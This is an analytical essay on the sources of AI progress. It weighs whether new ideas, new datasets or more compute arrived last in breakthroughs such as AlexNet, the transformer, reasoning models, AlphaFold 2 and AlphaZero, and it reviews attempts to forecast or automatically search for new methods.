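Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the change of design alone. Gundlach and colleagues multiply this by 3.7 for a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, and by 2.6 for everything else, for a total of about 3,360. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000 for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's total depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. If the true difference were 25% smaller or larger, the total would lie anywhere from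 485 to 35,860. That calculation holds the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, where the group has measurements, and other ways of varying the curve give an even wider range. The transformer accounts for most of the progress throughout, but its estimated contribution could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The LSTM may also deserve a better score. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large transformers, but very few did so for large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that a more thorough search could narrow the gap. They also deliberately used an old LSTM design that was available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) tested a modernised recurrent design and found that it reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute. So the 77 compares transformers with one particular recurrent network, and recurrence itself may not be what held the LSTM back.

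Separate evidence does support the growing gap. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained both designs on speech. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but the transformer's loss fell faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.197 against the LSTM's 0.167. By these figures, the transformer's relative position improves by a factor of about 1.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, a slower rise than for text.

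Sanderson and colleagues tested whether the effects of changes made after 2017 depend on scale by training models of about 50 and 110 million weights. Sparse attention, in which each word attends to only some of the earlier ones, needed about twice the normal compute in the smaller model (a gain of 0.52) and about the normal amount in the larger one (0.96). They classify some other changes, such as layer normalisation and a newer position pattern, as independent of scale. But the combined gain from these fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger, so they don't look independent, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend for any of the changes.

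### Compared with 2012

Like AlexNet, the transformer suited the chips of its time, so Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery applies to both. AlexNet's filters and the transformer's attention both reduce to large matrix multiplications, while an LSTM leaves much of the chip idle. In both designs, the parts also depended on each other. Dropout made AlexNet's large layers useful, and layer normalisation made it possible to train the transformer. Both designs beat their rivals by more as compute grew, so a small test would have understated their advantage, or in speech even favoured the older method.

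AlexNet and the transformer differ most in the age and origin of their parts. AlexNet drew on rounding-error analysis, cat neurophysiology, video games and an online marketplace for small tasks, and it used decades-old ideas that became practical only once the necessary data and chips were available. Most of the transformer's parts were one to three years old, and neural network researchers had developed nearly all of them for neural networks. The transformer did not depend on the arrival of a new dataset or machine. Its translation data dated from 2014, and the rival ConvS2S used the same data and also ran on GPUs. The transformer also relied on backpropagation and GPUs, which were older, but by 2017 every competitor had those.

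The transformer was also much more planned than the 2012 network. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton designed that network, but Li, Nvidia and Linnainmaa had not been working towards it. Google's researchers knew that recurrence was slowing down their own company's 2016 system, and they set out to replace it.

Finally, recombination means joining parts, and by 2016 Google had already joined attention, residual connections, an encoder and a decoder. The transformer became a different kind of system by removing recurrence. Arthur's account of technology can accommodate this, since engineers often replace one component with another, but people usually mean something else when they describe AlexNet as old parts put together. The benefits of removing recurrence also took longer to become clear than those of Krizhevsky's assembly. In 2018 someone who judged by translation quality alone could reasonably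 have stayed with an upgraded LSTM, because the case for the transformer rested on training that took less computation and on an advantage at scale that researchers measured only later.

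## Does a new idea, a new dataset or more computing power usually arrive last?

ImageNet and dropout were the last of AlexNet's parts to arrive, while in 2017 the new part was the transformer's design. If one kind of part usually arrived last, it would probably be the one that holds up progress, and researchers could put more effort into it. Several writers have argued that there is such a kind, but they disagree about which.

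### Six breakthroughs and the ages of their parts

The physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross made the case for datasets in his 2016 essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published on the website Edge. For six well-known AI successes, he worked out how many years earlier the key algorithm had been proposed and the key dataset had become available.

| Breakthrough | Key algorithm | Age (years) | Key dataset | Age (years) |
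|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: speech recognition | Hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences | 10 | *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, read aloud | 3 |
| 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout, a search method | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens (words and symbols) from Google's web and news pages | 0 |
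| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts, which combines specialised models | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| 2014: GoogLeNet recognises objects | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| 2015: Google DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games | Q-learning, a way of learning from rewards | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, with over 50 games | 2 |
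| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggests that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused until a large, good dataset appears. He thinks prioritizing datasets might bring breakthroughs about ten times faster than working on algorithms alone.

The averages depend heavily on how he dates the algorithms and datasets. In five of the six cases, the winning system used a variant of the algorithm in the table, but he dates the original. He dates the datasets by their latest version, so Watson's documents count as one year old, although Wikipedia, which was among them, opened in 2001.

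Other, equally reasonable ways of dating the algorithms and datasets shrink the gap between their average ages from 15.5 years to 6.7. DeepMind first described its variant of Q-learning in 2013, and GoogLeNet's nearest ancestor was AlexNet, so both algorithms could count as two years old. That lowers the average for algorithms from 18.2 years to 10.8. Dating Watson's documents from the start of Wikipedia raises the average for datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2.

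The table also has no column for hardware. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on 480 chess chips that IBM had designed for it and updated for the 1997 match. The grandmaster games mainly helped it choose its opening moves. By Wissner-Gross's own reasoning, the lack of these chips was what delayed computer chess.

Some of the datasets are new because the team collected them for the project. Google gathered its 1.8 trillion tokens in the year it used them, so their age doesn't show whether it could have gathered them earlier. The Arcade Learning Environment is a program that lets a learning system play old Atari games, not a dataset in the usual sense, and many of those games date from around 1980.

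A more basic problem is that all six cases are successes. To learn whether new datasets bring breakthroughs, one would also have to count the datasets that brought none, such as Caltech 101, Fei-Fei Li's collection of 9,000 images. If a field got a new standard dataset every five years and breakthroughs came at random times unrelated to the data, the latest dataset would still be only two and a half years old, on average, when a breakthrough came. That is close to Wissner-Gross's average of 2.7 years.

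Two of the successes are also smaller than he describes. He credits the 1994 system with "human-level spontaneous speech recognition", but it recognized newspaper articles read aloud, not spontaneous speech. Seventeen years later, Microsoft's best system still got 18.5% of the words wrong on recorded telephone conversations. DeepMind counted its program as human-level at an Atari game if it reached 75% of a professional tester's score. Without the speech case, however, the averages are 19.8 and 2.6 years, so these errors matter less than the dating.

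Wissner-Gross's weaker claim, that useful algorithms are often published long before they lead to breakthroughs, fits AlexNet well. He also guessed that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for a machine to pass standardised exams within a few years, given the right data. Language models passed such exams by 2023, but they relied on the transformer and on far more computing power than anyone had used for a neural network in 2016.

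### "No new ideas, only new datasets"

The AI researcher Jack Morris took the argument further in a 2025 essay, *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, which the online magazine Freethink reprinted. He names four breakthroughs behind today's language models and links each to a source of data that it opened up.

| Breakthrough | Date Morris gives | Source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 2012 | ImageNet |
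| Transformers and the first large language models | 2017–2018 | Text on the web |
| Learning from human feedback | 2022 | People's judgements of which text is better |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Programs that check answers |

Morris thinks the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s. The usual training objective for language models goes back to Claude Shannon's work on information in the 1940s, and the learning rule behind the last two rows dates from 1992. Morris says that if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers might have learned from the same web text with LSTMs or something else. He cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a different design until it matched BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, on the same data. He infers that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any design can learn from it.

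Morris gives his date for learning from human feedback only to the best of his knowledge, and it is wrong. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one, and the robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, hiring about 40 people to write and rank answers. A laboratory could have collected a similarly small and inexpensive dataset years earlier, but no language model before GPT-3 was good enough to make it worthwhile, so the language model was the last part to arrive.

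The transformer row fits the thesis even less well. The web was full of text long before 2017. By Wissner-Gross's account, Google's translation project had 1.8 trillion tokens in 2005, about six times the 300 billion OpenAI used to train GPT-3 fifteen years later. Language models still lacked a network design and enough computing power to use the text. Morris says the transformer "unlocked" the web, which concedes much of this, because the word implies that the text was already there.

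His example of the rival to BERT shows that two designs can reach the same quality on one dataset after a year's work, but not that they would need the same computing power to do so. The LSTMs that Hans Gundlach's group trained needed 8 to 29 times as much computing power as a transformer.

### How reasoning models came together

The last row of Morris's table, on reasoning models, is the best case for examining the parts one by one. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 but disclosed little about its training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a similar model, R1, in January 2025 and described its method.

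The oldest part is reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. Ronald Williams, one of the three authors of the famous 1986 paper on backpropagation, published the version that matters here in 1992. His rule, the policy gradient, lets a network make an attempt, scores the attempt, and then makes it more likely if the score was above average and less likely if it was below:

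change in weight = step size × (reward − average reward) × (rate at which the weight raises the log-probability of the attempt)

A model with one weight, w, shows how this works. Its chance of answering a problem correctly is p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w)). Suppose p is 20%, so w is −1.39. Raising w increases the log-probability of a right answer at a rate of 1 − p = 0.8 and decreases that of a wrong answer at a rate of p = 0.2. The model makes ten attempts and gets two right. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.2.

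- Each right answer contributes (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64.
- Each wrong answer contributes (0 − 0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04.
- The average over the ten attempts is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.16.

With a step size of 1, w rises to −1.23 and the chance of a right answer from 20% to 22.7%. Repeating the procedure on many problems raises it further. DeepSeek uses a similar rule that compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem.

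Suppose that the model's chance of a right answer is one in a million. All ten attempts will almost certainly fail, so every reward equals the average and the weight doesn't change. Even with 64 attempts, the chance of getting one right is about 1 in 16,000. A network with random weights would have a far smaller chance of solving a mathematics problem by stringing words together. The rule of 1992 was therefore useless for such problems until pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, produced models that were sometimes right. In 2022 researchers at Google also found that large language models solved more problems if they wrote out the intermediate steps, while small ones gained little.

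The remaining part is a program that can check the answer. In the AIME, an American mathematics contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the program only has to compare two numbers. For computer code, the program can compile the result and run tests. DeepSeek started from its pretrained model V3 and rewarded it for correct final answers and a fixed layout, with no examples of human reasoning to copy. The model's score on the AIME rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

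In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published figures that help separate the effect of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models by pretraining loss, which is their loss on text before any reinforcement learning, and by an index that combines many tests of ability. The numbers below are for OpenAI's models and come from a Chinese account of the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

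| Model | Type | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Ordinary | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and the two reasoning models predicted text almost equally well, but the reasoning models scored 15 to 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better and gained only 10 points. Reinforcement learning therefore added a great deal to a model that pretraining had already made capable.

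Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that, across many companies' models, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. Using a similar index, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1 came out, so reasoning models may not fully explain it.

Morris counts checking programs as a new source of data, and nobody had trained language models on them at this scale before. But compilers date from the 1950s, and mathematics contests with published answers are older still. The newest part was the pretrained model, V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, a month before R1. Companies made much of the special data after the breakthrough, when they knew it was worth making. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement learning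 environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring.

### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaZero

Two DeepMind systems that appear on neither list provide a test. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. Biologists determined each structure through laboratory work and deposited it to share their results with each other.

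Every two years, a contest called CASP asks research groups to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the protein a prediction puts in the right place. On the hardest proteins, DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which used convolutional networks, had a median score of about 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. The archive of measured structures had grown only modestly in between. The main change was a new network that relied on attention, which dates from 2014 and had spread widely since the transformer. Training took a few weeks on hardware that DeepMind described as comparable to 100 to 200 GPUs, much less than the largest language models of that year needed.

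For AlphaFold 2, the data archive was 49 years old and the idea arrived last. Data may still have been the limiting factor if the archive became large enough only recently, and nobody has shown how well AlphaFold 2's design would have done with the 13,000 or so structures available in 2000. But if an archive is dated by its latest update, as Wissner-Gross dated Watson's documents, one that adds structures every week is always new and will look like the limiting factor in any project that uses it.

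AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. It played against itself, starting with random moves, and trained a neural network on the results. Its parts were quite old. Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned partly by playing itself in the 1950s, and the kind of search AlphaZero used to choose moves dates from 2006. AlphaZero used no human games, yet it became stronger than DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo, which had begun by learning from about 30 million positions in human games and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

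AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, about 63 times as many as the 700,000 human games that Deep Blue had. It used 5,000 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. It seems better to say that computing power replaced the human data than to count the 44 million games as a new dataset. If they counted, every system that learns from its own play would have a new dataset, and the claim that data arrives last could never be false for them. This replacement works only where a program can supply the rules and judge the result, as in games or mathematics problems with known answers.

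| System | Age of main method (years) | Age of data (years) | Last part to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 23 (convolution with backpropagation) | 3 | Dropout |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 11 (its kind of search) | None collected | Enough fast chips |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 (transformer) | 15 (a comparable amount of text) | Enough computing power |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 6 (attention) | 49 | Its network design |
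| o1, 2024 | 32 (policy gradient) | Decades (problems with known answers) | A capable pretrained model |

The table includes judgements as well as dates, so someone else could fill in the last column differently. For example, AlphaZero's designers at DeepMind also combined search and learning in a way nobody had before. But on any fair reading, no single kind of part always arrived last, and none of the five rows lists a dataset as the last to arrive.

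### The case for computing power

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods able to use ever more computation win in the long run. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, he wrote, which satisfies them but helps only for a while. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computers get faster.

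Sutton's examples include AlexNet, which replaced hand-designed features with learned ones, and Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by searching deeply after many researchers had tried to copy how people understand chess. AlphaZero fits his argument even better. Gwern gives a similar explanation of why neural networks lost for so long, but Sutton also advises researchers to work on methods that will still be improving when computers are a thousand times faster.

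The lesson is about which kind of method wins, and it leaves open which part arrives last. Computing power grows fairly steadily, so a general method may go unused until computing power crosses some threshold, but the method must exist by then. Convolutional networks also have some knowledge of pictures built in, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected the same month in a reply called *A Better Lesson*. AlphaFold 2 also fits the lesson poorly, because its designers built in a good deal about the geometry and evolution of proteins. And ImageNet's 1.2 million labels took a vast amount of human work that faster computers did not replace.

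### Dividing the credit

Numbers might settle the matter if someone could measure how much of the progress came from each input. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried this for ImageNet. They collected published results for 124 models and fitted a formula for the share of pictures a model gets right on its first guess:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

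D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (years since 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images ÷ AlexNet's images)

σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C is the effective compute budget and D is the effective data budget. Because the two are multiplied, a shortage of either limits the result. The terms for years represent improvements in methods. Most of that improvement was in using compute more efficiently, which halved the compute needed every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months).

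Epoch AI, the research group where both authors worked, summarizes the result as about 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The split varies with the models compared. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, it was 65% algorithms and 35% compute. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a large transformer for images, it was 44% algorithms, 44% compute and 12% data.

These shares need an extra rule, as a calculation with the formula shows. Take a model of 2020 that has 1,000 times AlexNet's compute and the same number of training images. The formula gives these accuracies:

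| | AlexNet's compute | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| Methods of 2020 | 78.4% | 84.0% |

Upgrading the methods first adds 17.7 of the 23.3 points gained, or 76%, while upgrading them after the compute adds only 9 points, or 39%. Both orders are equally valid, so Erdil and Besiroglu average over all possible orders, which gives what economists call Shapley values. In this example, methods get about 57% of the gain and compute 43%.

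In the formula, improving one input adds less when the other has already improved, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. With complements, such as dropout and AlexNet's large layers, the opposite happens, and the averages are even less informative. In a simplified case where each adds nothing alone but the two together add ten points, whichever one the team adds second gets credit for all ten. Averaging gives each five points, regardless of what they cost, how hard they were to find or how long one existed before the other. If four parts are all indispensable, averaging gives each 25% of the gain. Measuring how much of the gain is lost when each part is removed gives each 100%, so the shares add up to 400%.

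The 10% for data covers only growth beyond 1.28 million images, because the calculation starts with AlexNet, which was already trained on ImageNet. It leaves out the earlier increase from thousands of labelled photographs to more than a million, which is the one that matters for 2012.

### Where data ends and algorithms begin

For language models, the answer depends on what counts as an algorithm. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models by combining published model recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025. Based on scores from ten fairly easy tests, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains hardly depended on each other, and simply adding the two effects explained 88% of the differences in scores.

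That seems to support Morris, but the two datasets differ largely in the method used to make them. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection required inventing a filter. Its makers trained a program to predict which text would improve a model, then used it to select from much larger amounts of web text. Patel and Han also warn that small models like theirs probably gain more from clean text than large ones do. They add that the main value of model research has been to make very large training runs possible, which a test at fixed compute doesn't measure.

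Other estimates combine algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts both as "software", and defines better software as whatever lets a model reach the same level with less compute. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) credits compute with 56% of the time that newer models save people on work tasks. It labels the remaining 44% algorithmic progress, though that remainder also includes users' growing skill with the tools. Engineering advances can instead be mistaken for compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping ever larger groups of chips busy takes constant invention, but an outside observer would see only more compute.

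Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, with compute growing about 5 times a year and data 2.5 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times. The MIRI estimate covers only 2023 to 2025 and includes training after pretraining. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and matching an existing level is easier than reaching a new one.

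Gundlach and colleagues show why even a precise definition of algorithmic progress may not give a single number. They extrapolate that the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text account for 88% of the gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The gain from each depends on the scale of training. A company that trains larger transformers every year without any new ideas will therefore appear to make steady algorithmic progress when compared with the LSTM, but none when compared with last year's transformer.

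### Kaplan's statement of December 2026

Kaplan wrote in his essay that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years, 机器之心 reports. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan expects that a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

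He has data that outsiders lack, and the claim is probably right in the sense he intends. But he was also arguing about policy. Some American laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic has been asking for a lower threshold. He was also counting only the compute used in a single training run. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies use it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. An algorithm that took many experiments to find counts as algorithmic progress in the final run, even though much of the money spent finding it went to compute.

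Having more of one input is also a reason to get more of the other. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic increased computing power in proportion, AI's share falls below 50%. One could also credit AI with the purchase, since the extra chips would have been worth less without AI.

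The gain from a little more of one input at a given time is easier to estimate. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, doubling AlexNet's compute in 2012 adds 1.8 points of accuracy, while doubling its training images adds 0.4. For the 2020 model with 1,000 times the compute, doubling the compute adds 0.3 points and doubling the images adds 0.5. The formula's estimates for data are uncertain, and the later differences are small. Still, by these estimates, data had replaced compute as the scarcer input within eight years because compute had become plentiful.

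## Can the next combination be predicted?

The next AlexNet is hard to predict partly because there are so many possible combinations. AlexNet combined four main parts, and a field with 1,000 known techniques has 499,500 possible pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion sets of four.

Modern computing power has made it almost feasible to test every pair of components. When Epoch AI tested in 2026 whether AI models could invent a training method, it gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time. Giving every pair the same amount would take about 1.5 billion GPU-hours, which a company with a million GPUs could supply in two months. Testing every triple would take the same GPUs 57 years, and testing every set of four would take about 14,000 years.

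Engineers start from a working system and change one thing at a time, which leaves at most 1,000 options at each step. Arthur and Polak's program also built its complicated circuits out of simpler ones that already worked. But this method can miss components that help only in combination. Without dropout, the large fully connected layers in Hinton's network of July 2012 made its results worse, so a team that tested the layers alone would have rejected them.

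### What hindsight hides

People mostly remember the combinations that worked. Gwern's *Timing Technology*, an essay on why good forecasts rarely make anyone rich, attributes this to survivorship bias, in which people forget the failures and the successes then look as if they had been certain.

Capsule networks are an example of a promising idea that failed. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published them in 2017 to address a weakness of convolutional networks. Max-pooling discards exact positions, so a network can detect two eyes, a nose and a mouth without registering that they are in the wrong places. A capsule is a group of units that describes one part of an object, including its position and tilt. Each capsule predicts what the whole object should look like, and the network strengthens the connections to the object most capsules agree on.

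Few image systems use capsules today. On the MNIST digits, capsules had an error of 0.25%, which was excellent for a small network. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error of about 10.6%, when the best convolutional networks were already below 4%. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported in 2019 that existing software ran the capsules' unusual operations very inefficiently on the available chips.

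In 2018, someone who had studied AlexNet's history could easily have bet on capsule networks. Like convolutional networks in the 1990s, they had a famous advocate, good results on digits, poor results on photographs and unsuitable hardware.

Another disappointment was DeepMind's differentiable neural computer, which joined a neural network to a separate memory that it learned to read and write. *Nature* published a paper on it in October 2016, and it could plan routes on a map of the London Underground. The transformer appeared eight months later, and language models came to rely on attention over their own input instead. Joining a network to a separate memory still seems natural, since ordinary computers also separate memory from processing.

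However, any list of failures depends on when it is written. In 2011, most computer vision researchers would have included neural networks. Capsules may still succeed if someone supplies a missing component.

### Forecasting which ideas researchers will join

One way to forecast combinations is to study past ones. For *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022; journal version 2023), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues collected the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers from 1992 to 2020. A program extracted 64,719 concepts, such as "decision tree", and linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. The resulting network had about 17.9 million links, less than 1% of the 2.1 billion possible pairs.

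Krenn and his co-authors then compared ten forecasting methods, several of them from a 2021 competition. Each method received 10 million pairs that no paper had yet linked and ranked them by the chance that a paper would link them within one, three or five years. The score was the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random pair that became linked above a random pair that did not. Guessing gives 50%. The best methods reached up to 93%, and more than 99.5% for pairs that at least three later papers linked.

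Even with these scores, it would be hard to pick out a single good combination, because only 1 to 3% of the pairs became linked. If the share was 2%, 200,000 of the 10 million pairs became linked and 9.8 million did not. With an AUC of 93%, a linked pair would rank below 7% of the unlinked pairs on average, or 686,000 pairs.

The strongest methods used hand-designed features of the network, such as the number of neighbours a concept has and the overlap between two concepts' neighbours. If one concept has 40 neighbours, another has 30 and they share 20, the overlap is 20 ÷ (40 + 30 − 20) = 0.4. Methods that learned their own features did worse, much as in image recognition before 2012. Krenn and colleagues were surprised and took this to mean that learned methods had a lot of room to improve.

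They could not explain why the triple links were so predictable. A likely reason is that a few popular concepts become linked to nearly everything. "Neural network" had far more links than any other concept, so it is easy to predict that researchers will apply neural networks to another subject.

This approach could not have picked out AlexNet. It ranks pairs that no paper has mentioned together, and researchers had already joined most pairs of AlexNet's parts, including convolution and backpropagation in the 1980s and neural networks and GPUs by 2004. The new step in 2012 was to combine all the parts in one system at a much larger size, which a network of pairs can't represent.

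Later work tried to forecast which new pairs of concepts would be important. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, used more than 21 million papers to link 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics, and recorded how many citations each link had received. They trained a neural network on pairs that were unlinked in 2016 and their citations by 2019, then tested it on pairs that were unlinked in 2019 and their citations by 2022.

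The AUC was above 0.9 for most citation thresholds, but much of that comes from predicting whether a pair will be linked at all, since a pair that no paper mentions gets no citations. Gu and Krenn therefore ran a harder test using only the pairs that did become linked. The network had to distinguish pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, and the AUC fell to about 0.67, not much better than chance. Among the 694 million pairs still unlinked in January 2023, the network ranked "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" highest, a pairing that Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

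Language models can forecast in sentences instead of pairs. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a field's papers up to a certain date, asked for up to five ranked ideas, and had another model judge whether later papers pursued them. The benchmark has 624 of these tests across 52 topics. Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but a separate check found that their forecasts were broader, and broader forecasts are easier to fulfil. Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the advantage came from breadth. *PreScience* (2026), another benchmark, sets a more specific task. When a model forecasts citations, it is also given the research team, its earlier papers and the new contribution.

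### Predicting whether an idea will work

Predicting that researchers will combine two ideas is different from predicting that the combination will work. Around 2010, many researchers were training deep networks on unlabelled images. A good forecast of research topics would have ranked that combination highly, but AlexNet, which was trained on labelled images, performed better. Popularity and success also influence each other, because researchers try popular combinations more often and so have more chances to make them work.

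Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested directly whether success can be predicted. They took pairs of methods that a conference paper had compared, described each method without its results, and asked language models which had won on most of the paper's tests. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method dated from after June 2024, when the training data for their main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

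They also recruited 25 language researchers and divided them into panels of five, each judging pairs from its own speciality. By majority vote, the panels got 22 of 45 pairs right (48.9%), about the same as chance. Even the best-performing expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, got only 60%. The experts often made mistakes when the more mathematical idea was the worse one.

A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers got 29 of the 45 right, or 64.4%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the comparison with the experts is suggestive but not conclusive. The system's 77% score on all 1,585 pairs is much firmer evidence.

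Ordinary language models scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as random guessing. The models probably did a little better than chance, because Wen's team asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and accepted an answer only if it was right both times. Flipping a coin for each answer would score 25%.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached 77.1% with a much smaller model trained on pairs from public leaderboards. GPT-5 got 61.1% on the same pairs. The smaller model's result is weaker evidence of foresight because they split the ideas from each period between training and testing, so the model learned from papers of the same years as those it had to judge.

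An accuracy of 77% would help a laboratory without making breakthroughs predictable. Suppose one new idea in 100 beats the existing method, and the system is right 77% of the time about good and bad ideas alike. Out of 10,000 ideas, it would approve 77 of the 100 good ones and 2,277 of the 9,900 bad ones. About one approved idea in 31 would be good, so the laboratory would need about a third as many experiments per success, but it would never test 23% of the good ideas.

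The system also learned only from ideas in accepted papers, and from results at whatever scale the researchers could manage. If a method does badly in small experiments but well in large ones, the system would learn to reject it.

### Machines that search for new methods

A computer can try many possibilities and keep the best, without predicting what will work. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) did this in *AutoML-Zero* with as little human guidance as they could. They represented a learning method as a short program with three parts, which set up the variables, make a prediction and learn from the correct answer. The instructions came from 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. The list excluded derivatives and everything specific to machine learning.

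The search imitates evolution. It starts with a population of empty programs. At each step it picks ten at random, copies the best one, makes a random change to the copy, adds it to the population and deletes the oldest program. The group's software could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core.

Only about one random program in 10 million did as well as the standard method at even fitting a straight-line relationship, although the group had made this test easier by fixing the programs' lengths and allowing only the necessary operations. On the harder of these simple tasks, as few as one in a trillion did. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

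In another test, the programs had to imitate a small neural network with random weights. When there was only one network, evolution produced a program with that network's weights written into it. When there were 100 networks with different weights, the program had to learn them, and evolution produced a two-layer network with rectified units, trained by backpropagation. Here too the group had allowed only the operations that such a network needs, which made the search much easier.

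Using the full list of operations, Real's team searched for programs that could tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs. The best one was right 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network given the same amount of computing.

With only 80 training pictures, 8 of 30 evolutionary searches added random noise inside the network, a technique that resembles dropout. With 800 pictures, none of the 30 did. This fits the view that dropout was mainly a remedy for having too few labels, and suggests that others could have found dropout by trial and error on a small problem.

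But AutoML-Zero could not have found AlexNet. Its programs had no way to express convolution, and each layer of a deep network would have had to evolve separately. Real and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of operations still favoured some kinds of method over others. People still decided what to include in the search, and their decisions determined much of what it could find.

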